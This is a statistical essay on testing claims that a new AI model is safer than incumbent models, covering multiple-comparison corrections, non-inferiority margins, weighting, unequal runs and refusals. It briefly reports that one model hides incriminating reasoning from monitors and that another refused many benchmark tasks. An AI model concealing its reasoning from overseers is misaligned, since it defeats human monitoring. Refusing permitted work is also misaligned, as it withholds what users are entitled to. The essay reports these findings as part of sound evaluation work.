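Srivastava, Dag and colleagues (2026), in *MoE-LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation*, chose a different safeguard. They compared eight systems: the language model Llama-3.1-8B and seven versions of it with extra multilingual training. They mainly wanted to know whether each version beat the original, which takes seven comparisons, but they tested all 28 pairs on each benchmark and applied Holm's correction to all of them.

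They explain that this keeps the number of tests independent of which systems rank highest. If they had compared only the top three after seeing the ranking, they could have corrected for just three pairs, even though those three were selected from eight systems. They did something similar earlier in the study, when they chose the group of tests after seeing the ranking, and they acknowledge that the correction there was less strict.

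Correcting for more tests reduces power. Holm's method starts with a threshold of 0.0018 for 28 tests, compared with 0.0071 for the seven comparisons with the original model. A developer that chooses its question before the runs can correct for a short list of tests, as Zhou and colleagues did.

### Harm categories, languages and metrics

A pooled contrast reduces the number of comparisons between models but not the number of outcomes the developer measures. The harmful-request test for Fable 5.1 covers 16 policy areas, seven languages and two settings, which make 224 combinations. If no real differences existed, a developer that ran one contrast in each combination at the 5% level would get about 11 false positives on average.

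Using several metrics and graders creates more chances for a false positive. Zhou and colleagues corrected separately for each combination of outcome and grader, and point out that this does not limit the error rate across all of them. With two outcomes and two graders, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 20%. There is no fixed rule for which tests to correct together. Frane describes the choice as "somewhat subjective, but not completely arbitrary", and recommends considering how people will use the results.

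The simplest remedy is to name one primary outcome, such as the overall harmless response rate in one setting with a fixed mix of requests. Only the contrast on that outcome can support the claim that the new model is safer. The developer still publishes results for each area and language, but treats them as descriptive.

A developer that wants to make more than one claim can test in a fixed order. Frane suggests running the primary test first, at the usual threshold. If it is significant, the researcher runs the secondary tests with a correction for their number. Otherwise, no secondary test can count as significant. This keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% or less. If the primary null hypothesis is true, a false positive can occur only if the primary test gives one, which happens 5% of the time. If the primary null hypothesis is false, only the secondary tests can produce false positives,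 and their correction limits those.

The developer can also put all the tests in order, run each at the 0.05 level and stop at the first that is not significant. A false positive can occur only if the first true null hypothesis in the sequence gives a significant result, and the chance of that is 5%. The invented example below compares this method with Holm's.

| Position in the plan | Test | p-value | Fixed order | Holm |
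|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All harmful requests | 0.010 | Significant | Significant |
| 2 | Child safety | 0.030 | Significant | Not significant |
| 3 | Self-harm | 0.080 | Not significant, stop | Not significant |
| 4 | Election integrity | 0.001 | No claim possible | Significant |

The fixed order allows a claim about child safety that Holm's method does not, but the developer gives up the claim about election integrity, even though that test has the smallest p-value. Testing in a fixed order works best when some outcomes clearly matter more than others. It would be invalid if the developer chose the order after seeing the p-values, so the plan should state the order.

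These rules apply to claims of improvement. If a child-safety score falls sharply, the developer should investigate even if that test comes last in the order or misses a corrected threshold. A false alarm means repeating the evaluation, while ignoring a real decline could harm children who use the model.

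## What "safer than the incumbents" can mean

"Safer than the incumbents" could mean safer than their average or safer than every one of them, and a model can easily pass the first test but fail the second. A developer's plan can specify the models, the items and the threshold and still leave unclear which of the two the developer is trying to prove.

### Five claims and their tests

Let μ₀ be the new model's underlying harmless response rate and μ₁, …, μₘ the rates of m incumbents. Each claim has its own null hypothesis, which the developer has to reject before making the claim.

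| Claim | Null hypothesis | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than the incumbents' average | μ₀ is at or below the average of μ₁, …, μₘ | One planned contrast |
| Safer than at least one incumbent | μ₀ is at or below every μᵢ | Dunnett's or Holm's method; one success is enough |
| Safer than certain incumbents, listed by name | μ₀ ≤ μᵢ, a separate hypothesis for each incumbent | Dunnett's or Holm's method; the developer lists those it beat |
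| Safer than every incumbent | μ₀ is at or below at least one μᵢ | The min test: every comparison must succeed |
| No less safe than a reference model | μ₀ is below the reference model's rate by the margin δ or more | A non-inferiority test |

All tests in this section are one-sided at a level of 0.025, so the cut-off for a single test is still 1.96. A test succeeds when the 95% confidence interval lies entirely on the favorable side of the null value.

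A model safer than every incumbent is also safer than their average, and a model safer than the average must be safer than at least one incumbent. A significant contrast with the average therefore shows that the new model is safer than at least one incumbent, but not which one. Buchheister and Lehmacher describe the same limitation in two tests for drug combinations, which can show that some combination works better than its component drugs, but not which one.

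In the Claude.ai results, Fable 5.1 beat the average of the three available incumbents, so the first two claims hold. It also beat Opus 5 and, by 0.33 points (± 0.11), Sonnet 5, so Anthropic could list both by name. But it was level with Fable 5, so the data do not show that it is safer than every incumbent. Whether it is "no less safe" than Fable 5 depends on the margin. The interval for that difference extends to −0.12 points, which satisfies a margin of 0.2 points but not one of 0.1.

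### How a model can beat the average and trail the best

Suppose four incumbents have harmless response rates of 90%, 90%, 90% and 98%, and the new model has 95%. The new model is 3 points above the incumbents' average of 92% but 3 points below the best incumbent.

Both statements are true, so more data will not decide between them. With 2,000 independent runs per model, the new model's lead over the incumbent average and its shortfall against the best incumbent are each about 5.2 standard errors from zero. Switching to the new model from one of the weaker incumbents would reduce harmful answers to such requests from 100 to 50 per 1,000, while switching from the best incumbent would increase them from 20 to 50 per 1,000.

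Now the developer adds a fifth incumbent with a rate of 80%. The incumbents' average falls to 89.6%, and the new model's lead over it grows from 3 points to 5.4, although the new model has not changed. The test statistic rises from 5.2 to 9.4, so the evidence looks much stronger. The comparison with the best incumbent does not change. Adding any incumbent with a rate below the current average has the same effect.

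### Who chooses the pool

The developer chooses the incumbents, and usually picks its own earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra bases its comparisons on one predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Opus 5 card mainly compares the model with Opus 4.8, and its harmful-request table lists only Anthropic models. Neither document is much help to a customer choosing between companies.

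Even within one company's models, the choice of incumbents can make a new model look better or worse. Opus 4.8 is in the July table for Opus 5, with the highest API rate at 97.46%, but not in the September table for Fable 5.1. Opus 5's figures are identical in both tables, so the two rounds of testing were probably similar. If we add Opus 4.8 to the incumbents, Fable 5.1's shortfall on the API grows from 2.09 points to 2.23. On Claude.ai, where Opus 4.8 scored only 98.79%, Fable 5.1's lead grows from 0.44 points to 0.51.

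The developer also has to say which measurement of an incumbent it will use. Anthropic reported a rate of 98.51% for Fable 5 on Claude.ai in July and 99.54% in September, while the figures for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 did not change. Fable 5.1 would be one percentage point safer than its predecessor by the July figure, but level with it by the September one. The plan should require the developer to rerun every incumbent under the same conditions as the new model.

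Outsiders often cannot see these decisions. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers take positions on what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The choice of baseline would fit well in that taxonomy. For biological risks, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* identifies differing baselines as one reason regulators find it hard to compare developers' evaluations.

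A rule for choosing the incumbents is harder to manipulate than a list of them. For example, a developer could commit to including every model it currently sells and every rival above a stated market share on a stated date. The developer would then be unable to add an obsolete model that nobody uses or leave out a strong rival.

### How to weight the incumbents

An equal-weight average treats every name on the list alike. There are at least two other reasonable choices, and in the four-incumbent example they give very different answers:

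| Weighting | Incumbents' average | New model's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92.0% | 3.0 |
| By distinct underlying model, if the three at 90% are one model under three names | 94.0% | 1.0 |
| By use, if the best incumbent handles 70% of requests and the others 10% each | 95.6% | −0.6 |

Weighting the incumbents by use shows whether there would be fewer harmful answers if everyone switched to the new model, which is the question that matters most for public safety. It assumes that users of different models send similar requests, which may not be true. A developer also knows its own traffic much better than its rivals', and market shares change quickly, so the plan has to specify the source and date of the usage figures.

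Weighting by underlying model prevents a developer from counting one system twice. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, should get one share between them. On the API, this weighting changes Fable 5.1's shortfall by less than 0.1 points because the incumbents there have similar rates. It would matter more if a developer sold a weak model under several names.

Equal weights are the easiest to explain and need no outside data, so they are a sensible default when the incumbents have similar scores. An analyst can also create a fourth set of weights by accident if they pool all the incumbents' runs when some models have more runs than others.

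### Safer than every incumbent

The strongest claim has a simple test. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980; published as an article in 1982) considers a buyer of upholstery fabric. The fabric has to meet separate standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance, and a strong fabric that catches fire easily is no use. Berger's rule is to test each property at the ordinary significance level and accept the fabric only if it passes every test.

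Rubin and Frane agree that this rule, which statisticians call an intersection-union test, needs no correction for the number of tests. An unacceptable fabric falls short of at least one standard. The test for that standard has at most a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing it, and its chance of passing all the tests can be no higher. The error rate comes closest to 2.5% when the fabric just misses one standard and easily meets all the others.

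Laska and Meisner (1989), in *Testing Whether an Identified Treatment Is Best*, apply the idea to comparing one treatment with K rivals, which is the developer's situation. They call it the min test because the smallest of the K test statistics determines the result. The guarantee holds however strongly the comparisons are correlated.

Two invented sets of results against four incumbents show how the min test differs from Holm's method:

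| Test statistics | Holm's method | Min test |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3, 2.2, 2.1, 2.0 | No claim | Safer than all four |
| 5.1, 3.0, 2.6, 1.9 | Safer than the first three | No claim |

In the first row, the developer can make a stronger claim with the min test than with Holm's method because it agreed to make no claim if any comparison failed. In the second row, it has to keep that agreement and make no claim. A developer that switches to Holm's method after one comparison fails gets two chances to make a claim, so the 2.5% limit no longer applies.

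Requiring the new model to beat every incumbent reduces statistical power. Suppose the new model is safer than four equally safe incumbents, by enough to give each comparison an 80% chance of success. If the scores are equally precise and independent, all four comparisons will succeed only about 56% of the time. Raising this to 80% takes about one and a half times as many runs. In the earlier example, with rates near 96% and a true difference of one point, that means about 8,900 runs per model instead of 6,000.

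The min test is also very cautious when the models are all alike. If the new model and four incumbents have the same underlying rate, it wrongly declares the new model the safest in fewer than one evaluation in 1,000, far below the permitted 2.5%. *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities* (Liu and Berger, 1993) constructs tests that gain power by using more of the permitted error rate. But Laska and Meisner had shown that the min test is the most powerful test in which a better result against one incumbent can never turn a pass into a failure. With a more powerful test, that could sometimes happen, and a developer would struggle to explain it in a system card.

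Jason Hsu's method of multiple comparisons with the best is an alternative for a developer that wants to estimate how much the models differ as well as decide which is safest. It gives each model a confidence interval for the difference between its rate and the best rate among the others. A model is the safest of the group if its interval lies above zero, and some other model is at least as safe if the interval lies at or below zero. The developer doesn't have to guess which incumbent will be the best, and readers can see how far behind the safest model the new one might be.

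### Why "comparable" needs a margin

Developers often want to say only that a new model is no worse. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic states that the model "performs comparably" to Opus 4.8 across its safeguards evaluations. Two of the results behind this statement look quite different from each other:

| API, no system prompt | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Difference, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
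| Harmful requests, single-turn | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 97.46% (± 0.13) | −1.12 | −1.33 to −0.91 |
| Child safety, multi-turn | 86% (± 4) | 89% (± 3) | −3 | −8 to 2 |

The intervals treat each ± as half the width of a 95% interval and the models' results as independent.

The single-turn difference is highly significant. Opus 5 gave about 37 harmful answers per 1,000 requests and Opus 4.8 about 25. Calling the models "comparable" is a judgement that the gap is too small to matter. Anthropic discloses that Opus 5's rate of harmless answers was slightly lower, and traces the gap mainly to requests about illegal substances and disordered eating.

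The child-safety difference is not significant, but its interval includes a fall of 8 points, which would mean that Opus 5 behaves inappropriately in 19% of these conversations instead of 11%. If a non-significant result were enough to call two models comparable, a developer could make any model look comparable by running a very small test.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer fixes a margin δ, the largest shortfall that it would still call "no worse". The null hypothesis is that the new model falls short by δ or more. With ψ as the new model's rate minus the reference model's, the test statistic is

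z = (ψ̂ + δ) / SE.

The developer can claim non-inferiority if z is above 1.96, or equivalently if the lower end of the 95% interval for ψ is above −δ. The reference can also be an average of several incumbents, since only the weights in the contrast change.

Suppose the reference model has a rate of 97.0%, the new model has 96.8%, and the margin is one point. The conclusion depends on the number of independent runs:

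| Runs per model | 95% interval for the difference | Ordinary two-sided test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.72 to 1.32 | No significant difference | Not shown |
| 5,000 | −0.88 to 0.48 | No significant difference | No worse, by this margin |
| 100,000 | −0.35 to −0.05 | Significantly less safe | No worse, by this margin |

The first two rows would look identical in a system card that reported only significance, but only the second supports the claim. In the last row, the new model is slightly less safe, and the developer can report this along with the fact that the loss is well inside the margin. If the two models are equally safe, with true rates of 97%, a test with a one-point margin needs about 4,600 runs per model for 80% power. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed.

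Opus 5's interval for single-turn harmful requests ends at −1.33, so it would pass with a margin of 1.5 points but fail with a margin of one point. Anyone choosing the margin now would already know which result it gives, so the plan has to specify it.

### Choosing a margin for rare, severe harms

A margin of one percentage point may be tolerable for requests where a harmful answer adds little to what a search engine would provide, but it is far too loose for severe harms. If the reference model gives a harmful answer to 1 request in 1,000, this margin would allow the new model to give harmful answers to 11 in 1,000.

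It is better to start with how much extra real-world harm the margin would permit. The developer estimates how many such requests the model will receive and decides how many additional harmful answers it could justify accepting, perhaps allowing for the chance that an answer leads to injury. With two million requests a year and a limit of 200 additional harmful answers, the margin is 200 / 2,000,000, or 0.01 percentage points. Test prompts are usually harder than real ones, so a developer that uses this margin on a test also has to justify how it converts test failures into failures in use.

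With such a small margin, the test needs roughly 160,000 runs per model for 80% power if both models give harmful answers to one request in 10,000. The developer may do better to set an absolute ceiling on the failure rate. If a model gives no harmful answers in about 37,000 independent runs, the upper limit for its failure rate, at the same 2.5% level, is 0.01%. This doesn't show that the model is as safe as its predecessor, but a ceiling may be the more relevant standard for the worst harms.

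Setting the margin to zero, on the grounds that no loss of safety is acceptable, turns the test into an ordinary test of superiority. A new model that is exactly as safe as the old one would then pass only 2.5% of the time, so the developer is requiring every new model to be an improvement. That may be a good policy for some harms, but the developer should choose it deliberately.

Margins can also add up. If each release is allowed to be one point less safe than the one before, safety could fall five points over five releases even though each one passes its test. Comparing several releases with the same reference model prevents this.

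### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" model

European rules already attach consequences to one comparative safety claim. The European Commission describes *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as a voluntary tool that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. According to Martino Lena, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's obligations for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

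The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code applies to the most advanced models. It covers "systemic risks" such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. For each risk, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
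- The new model's scores on light-weight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, for instance in the models' tendencies or safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

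The second condition concerns what a model is able to do, so a harmless response rate would not satisfy it. A lower capability score counts in the new model's favour, because a model with less knowledge of pathogens can give less help to someone building a weapon. Refusals and other safeguards count only under the third condition.

A pooled average would not be enough either, because the glossary in the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) specifies that comparisons between models refer to a single version of each. The word "all" in the second condition also gives it the form of Berger's fabric test, so a low score on one benchmark cannot make up for a high score on another. For example, Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated chemical and biological evaluations, and slightly better on some. Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 to be stronger in this area, based on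 other evidence. To use Mythos 5 as the reference, Anthropic would have to show that the increases in score were negligible or did not materially raise the risk.

The code does not put a number on "negligible", but it requires developers to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". The noisier the benchmark, the further below the reference model the new one should score. Reading "negligible" as permission to ignore any non-significant difference would conflict with this requirement and reward small tests. The natural way to meet both the "negligible" and safety-margin requirements is a non-inferiority test on each benchmark, with a small margin fixed beforehand. The glossary lists large enough samples and measures of statistical significance and power among the ways of showing that an evaluation is sound.

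A similarly safe model is exempt from independent external evaluation for the risk in question, and its developer need not publish a summary of its safety report. *The EU Code of Practice*, a FAR.AI talk, calls the clause broad and gives the example of a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. If the company can show that the large model is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it can build on that work.

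The code also limits the drift caused by always comparing with the latest model. To serve as a reference, a model must have gone through the full risk assessment itself, or have been on the market before the code appeared. The developer must also know the reference model well. The code assumes this for the developer's own models, but a developer can rarely know a rival's model that well. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

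### What one overall score can hide

An average over harm categories has the same weakness as an average over incumbents. Suppose a test weights 16 categories equally, and the new model improves by half a point in 15 of them but gets worse by 5 points in the last. Its overall rate rises by about 0.16 points, and with enough runs that improvement is statistically significant. If the last category is child safety, few people would call the model safer.

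The problem also affects properties that harmless response rates don't measure. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. But Astra is also harder to monitor, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. OpenAI lists this as a separate finding, which is much more useful than a single verdict of "safer".

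A developer can protect against hidden regressions by making the joint claim that the new model is safer overall and is not worse in any category by more than that category's margin. By Berger's argument, the developer can test each part at the ordinary significance level. But power is again lower, because every part must succeed. With 16 independent categories, each non-inferiority test needs a power of 98.6% for all of them to succeed 80% of the time, which takes about 2.2 times as many runs in every category as a power of 80% would. A developer that can't do that many runs could restrict the joint claim to the few categories where a regression would be most serious and report the rest descriptively.

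Harmlessness also needs a second contrast, on the over-refusal rate (the share of benign requests that a model declines), because a model that refuses everything has a harmless response rate of 100%. On the API, Opus 5 refused 0.09% of benign requests (± 0.02) and Opus 4.8 refused 0.35% (± 0.04). Compared with its predecessor, Opus 5 gave about 11 more harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests and about 3 fewer needless refusals per 1,000 benign ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious the harmful answers were and how many benign requests the model receives for each harmful one, a judgement that adding the two rates together would hide.

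This judgement is unnecessary if the new model is better on one measure and no worse on the other, which economists call a Pareto improvement. OpenAI makes this claim for Astra's handling of harmful and benign requests. To test such a claim, a developer could plan a superiority contrast on harmful requests and a non-inferiority contrast on benign ones, and require both to succeed.

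## Unequal numbers of runs and unequal variances

Developers rarely test every model the same number of times, so even a carefully planned contrast can involve unequal numbers of runs. On Anthropic's harmful-request test, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 appear, based on the published margins, to have had about twice as many runs as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The contrasts are still usable, but the simple rule for orthogonality no longer guarantees uncorrelated estimates, and the textbook standard error can be badly wrong.

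### When contrasts stay uncorrelated

Suppose the models' results are independent, and model i has nᵢ runs with variance σᵢ². Two contrasts with weights aᵢ and bᵢ are uncorrelated if

Σ aᵢbᵢσᵢ² / nᵢ = 0.

With equal runs and equal variances, this reduces to the rule that the products of the weights add up to zero.

A model affects the sum only if both contrasts give it a nonzero weight. Contrasts among the incumbents give the new model zero weight, so its number of runs does not affect the sum. Even if a developer tests the new model ten times as often as the others, or loses half its runs, the "new model against the pool" contrast is still uncorrelated with any difference between incumbents that have equal numbers of runs and equal variances.

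Inequality among the incumbents does matter. Suppose the new model and incumbents A and B have 1,000 runs each, but incumbent C has only 200. The developer compares the new model with the pool (1, −⅓, −⅓, −⅓) and compares A and B with C (0, ½, ½, −1). If all runs have variance σ²:

- The covariance is σ²(−⅙/1,000 − ⅙/1,000 + ⅓/200) = 0.00133σ².
- The variances of the two contrasts are 0.00178σ² and 0.00550σ².
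- The correlation is 0.00133 / √(0.00178 × 0.00550) = 0.43.

The two contrasts are correlated because both include C's noisy score. If C scores low by chance, the new model looks safer than the pool, and A and B look safer than C.

Mildly unequal numbers of runs do little harm. Howell (2017), in *Contrasts for Unequal Sample Sizes*, works through four contrasts on five groups of between five and nine observations. He calls the contrasts orthogonal, which is true of the weights, but the estimates have correlations of up to about 0.14. The contrasts also no longer divide the variation between groups exactly. Their sums of squares, calculated from his t statistics, add up to about 1,338, while the between-group total is 1,561.

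In the 2023 lecture notes, Gonzalez gives the condition for unequal samples but prefers to define orthogonality by the weights alone. This definition keeps the developer's questions the same however many runs each model gets. But a reader may take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", so a developer with very unequal numbers of runs should also report the correlation.

### Why weighting by runs changes the question

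An analyst can remove the correlation by weighting each incumbent by its number of runs, which has the same effect as pooling all the incumbents' runs. In the example, A and B each get 5/11 of the baseline weight and C gets 1/11. This lowers the standard error of the new model's lead by about 10%.

Weighting the incumbents by number of runs makes the baseline depend on which models the developer tested most. Suppose A and B each have a harmless response rate of 96%, C has 90% and the new model has 95%. The incumbents' equal-weight average is 94.0%, so the new model is one point above it. With the same rates, the average weighted by runs is 95.5%, and the new model is half a point below it.

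Howell shows the same effect with two small groups, one with two scores averaging 5.5 and the other with five scores averaging 10. The average of the two means is 7.75, but the average of all seven scores is 8.71. He prefers to weight the means equally unless there is a good reason not to, such as sample sizes that reflect the sizes of real populations. Unequal weights would therefore make sense if a developer had sampled runs in proportion to each model's actual traffic, but not if a model got extra runs because it was cheap to test.

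If the variances differ too, removing the correlation requires weights proportional to nᵢ/σᵢ², which also give the smallest standard error. On the API, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 would together get about 64% of the weight in Fable 5.1's baseline, mainly because Anthropic tests them with thinking both on and off. The shortfall would fall only from 2.09 points to 2.03, because the incumbents have similar rates. The effect could be larger in other tables. With equal runs, a model with a rate of 99% would get nearly five times the weight of one with 95%, because its scores vary much less. The baseline would then favour the safest incumbents, and a model with a perfect score would get infinite weight because its estimated variance is zero.

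A developer should use equal weights, or weights chosen for a substantive reason such as market share, and calculate the standard error from the actual runs.

### Standard errors and degrees of freedom

Many textbooks calculate a contrast's standard error from one pooled variance for all groups. The result can be wrong even when every model has the same number of runs. Suppose a new model has a rate of 95%, four incumbents each have a rate of 99.5%, and each model has 1,000 runs. The correct standard error for the difference between the new model and the incumbents' average is 0.70 percentage points, but the pooled formula gives 0.41. The new model's variance should count in full and the incumbents' variance should count for a quarter, but pooling with equal runs swaps these weights.

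If the new model has the higher rate, the error is in the opposite direction. The pooled formula gives 0.70 instead of 0.41, so a developer could miss a real improvement.

Gonzalez reports a growing preference among applied statisticians for testing contrasts with separate variances. That means using the standard-error formula given earlier, with each model's variance sᵢ² estimated from its own runs. The cut-off for the test comes from a t distribution, whose degrees of freedom measure how well the data determine the standard error. In the usual approximation, named after Welch and Satterthwaite, they are

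df = (Σ vᵢ)² / Σ [ vᵢ² / (nᵢ − 1) ], where vᵢ = cᵢ²sᵢ²/nᵢ.

Model i contributes vᵢ to the squared standard error. If one model contributes nearly all of it, the degrees of freedom are close to that model's number of runs minus one. Suppose a developer tests its new model on 20 long tasks and each of four existing models on 200, and the scores are equally variable. The 820 runs give only about 20 degrees of freedom, and the cut-off is 2.09 instead of 1.96. With thousands of runs per model, the cut-off is 1.96 either way, so only the choice of standard error matters.

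### Where unequal runs come from

Developers often copy existing models' scores from earlier reports instead of running the models again. Anthropic explains in the Fable 5.1 card that its figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies' published results or from public leaderboards. The number of runs, the prompts and the settings used to produce such figures may all differ from those used for the new model.

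The number of runs also varies with the reasoning settings. If the ± margin is half the width of a 95% interval and the runs are independent, the number of runs is about p(1 − p)(1.96/margin)². The table below applies this formula to the API results for all harmful requests and for disordered eating, one of the areas the harmful-request test covers.

| Model | Margin, all harmful requests | Implied runs | Margin, disordered eating | Implied runs |
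|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.15 | 55,000 | 0.53 | 3,900 |
| Opus 5 | 0.16 | 53,000 | 0.56 | 3,700 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.20 | 27,000 | 0.66 | 1,800 |
| Fable 5 | 0.21 | 26,000 | 0.67 | 1,800 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 3,600 | 0.96 | 1,700 |

Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 appear to have twice as many runs as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as we would expect if Anthropic ran the same prompts once in each thinking setting.

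Fable 5.1's margin for all harmful requests is 3.5 to 5 times as wide as the incumbents', and Anthropic does not explain why. The disordered-eating results make it unlikely that the reason is far fewer runs. For each incumbent, the full test has 14 or 15 times as many runs as the disordered-eating test. If fewer runs explained Fable 5.1's wider margin, its full test would have only twice as many runs as its disordered-eating test, leaving about 1,900 for all the other policy areas. Its child-safety result, 99.90% (± 0.15), would account for about 1,700 of those by itself.

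If Fable 5.1 had the same ratio as the incumbents, it would have about 25,000 runs and a margin of about 0.28. The margin on Claude.ai implies a similar number, roughly 28,000. So Anthropic may have calculated the 0.73 from a subset of the runs or with a different formula, or the figure may be a mistake. With a margin of 0.28, Fable 5.1's shortfall against the incumbents' average would be 2.09 ± 0.29 instead of 2.09 ± 0.74, which would support the same conclusion more strongly. If Anthropic instead widened the margin because many prompts resemble each other, the incumbents' margins are probably too narrow.

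A developer can avoid much of this by rerunning the existing models. Anthropic changed the tasks and the grader in an automated test of how well its safeguards resist attackers, then retested Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with eight runs per model.

### Refused and replaced runs

A plan with the same number of runs for each model can still produce unequal numbers of scores, because some calls fail and some models refuse to answer. If 35% of a model's runs go missing at random, its standard error rises by about 24%, but its score stays unbiased. Refusals are a bigger problem because they depend on the prompt and so can bias the score.

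*Claude's Benchmark Problems* (The Batch, 2026) describes how outside evaluators struggled with this when they tested Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic's classifiers for topics such as biology flagged a prompt on the API, the evaluator got a refusal unless they had chosen to retry it on Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts automatically.

On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and handed them to Opus 4.8. The coding tool Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so an evaluator who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. The pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks Fable 5 completed alone, 17.6% on the tasks it handed over, and 22.0% for the combined results.

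How evaluators score refusals can affect results more than sampling error does. Vals AI, a company that tests models, published results for Fable 5 both with Opus 4.8's answers in place of refusals and with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th. Its score on the company's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because most of that index covers subjects the classifiers rarely flag.

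In a safety test, refusals raise the score instead, because refusing a harmful request counts as a harmless answer. Classifiers therefore raise the harmless response rate, but they also raise the refusal rate on benign requests. Dropping the flagged prompts can also make a model look safer. Suppose a model gives harmless answers to 99% of unflagged harmful requests and 90% of flagged ones, and the classifiers flag 35%. Its rate over all harmful requests is 95.9%, but an evaluator who leaves out the flagged ones will report 99%. More runs would make that estimate more precise without correcting its bias.

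Replaced runs can also hide a difference. If Opus 4.8 is one of the existing models and also answers 35% of the new model's prompts, the evaluator is comparing Opus 4.8 with itself on those prompts.

To make a claim about the model, the developer should switch the classifiers off, which outsiders usually can't do. If the claim is about the product, the fallback's answers should count, because the fallback is part of the product. In both cases, the plan should state which claim is being made, and the report should give the number of refused, replaced and failed runs for each model.

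When runs are missing, the developer can calculate the contrast twice, once with all the new model's missing answers scored as harmful and once with all scored as harmless. If 1% are missing, the two results differ by one percentage point. A difference that size is enough to reverse many comparisons in Anthropic's tables.

### Rates near 0% or 100%

Safety scores are often close to 100%, where the variance p(1 − p) changes quickly with the rate. In the July card, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 refused 0.12% (± 0.15) of benign child-safety requests on Claude.ai. In the September card, the figure was 0.45% (± 0.29). The margin nearly doubled, but both results are consistent with about 2,050 runs, so the higher rate alone accounts for the wider margin.

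The usual standard error is zero for a perfect score, so a more sensible limit on the failure rate is needed. If a model fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit of p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A model with no failures in 300 runs could still fail 1% of the time. At the stricter 2.5% level, the limit is about 3.7/n.

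Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 100% of the multi-turn child-safety conversations on Claude.ai, but Anthropic reported no margin of error. The margin for the API version of the test is consistent with about 140 conversations. If the Claude.ai test used the same number, Fable 5.1's true rate of inappropriate behavior could still be about 2%, which is no better than the rate measured for Fable 5 (98% ± 2 appropriate).

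Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how often the usual intervals fail in small evaluations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. These intervals extend 1.96 standard errors on each side of the sample mean because, by the central limit theorem (CLT), the mean of a large independent sample is approximately normally distributed.

The team drew 100 underlying success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They repeated this experiment of 80,000 evaluations five times and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. The usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer items. Intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, were also too narrow.

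The 92.5% coverage is an average over all success rates, and coverage is much worse near 0% and 100%. If a model's true harmless response rate is 99%, it has a 37% chance of a perfect score on 100 items. The usual interval then has no width and misses the true rate, so it contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

For a single model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two alternatives:

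- Wilson's interval includes every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from p itself. For 140 successes in 140 runs, it extends from 97.3% to 100%.
- A Bayesian interval starts by treating all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the probabilities for the underlying rate follow a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution. For the same 140 successes, the middle 95% of this distribution runs from 97.4% to 99.98%.

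One way to compare two independent models is to draw many possible rates from each model's Beta distribution, subtract one model's rates from the other's, and take the middle 95% of the differences. A developer could extend this to any contrast by drawing a rate for every model and applying the contrast's weights to each set of draws.

The Bayesian method performed very well in the simulations, but most of them drew the true rates from the same distribution that the method assumes. In other simulations, where the model was better or worse than the method assumed, the method generally did no worse than the usual interval.

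However, the method can mislead when models have near-perfect scores and very different numbers of runs. If a new model has no failures in 100 runs and an incumbent has none in 10,000, the method gives a 99% probability that the incumbent is safer. This is because the starting assumption that all failure rates are equally likely has much more influence on the new model's estimate, which is based on less data.

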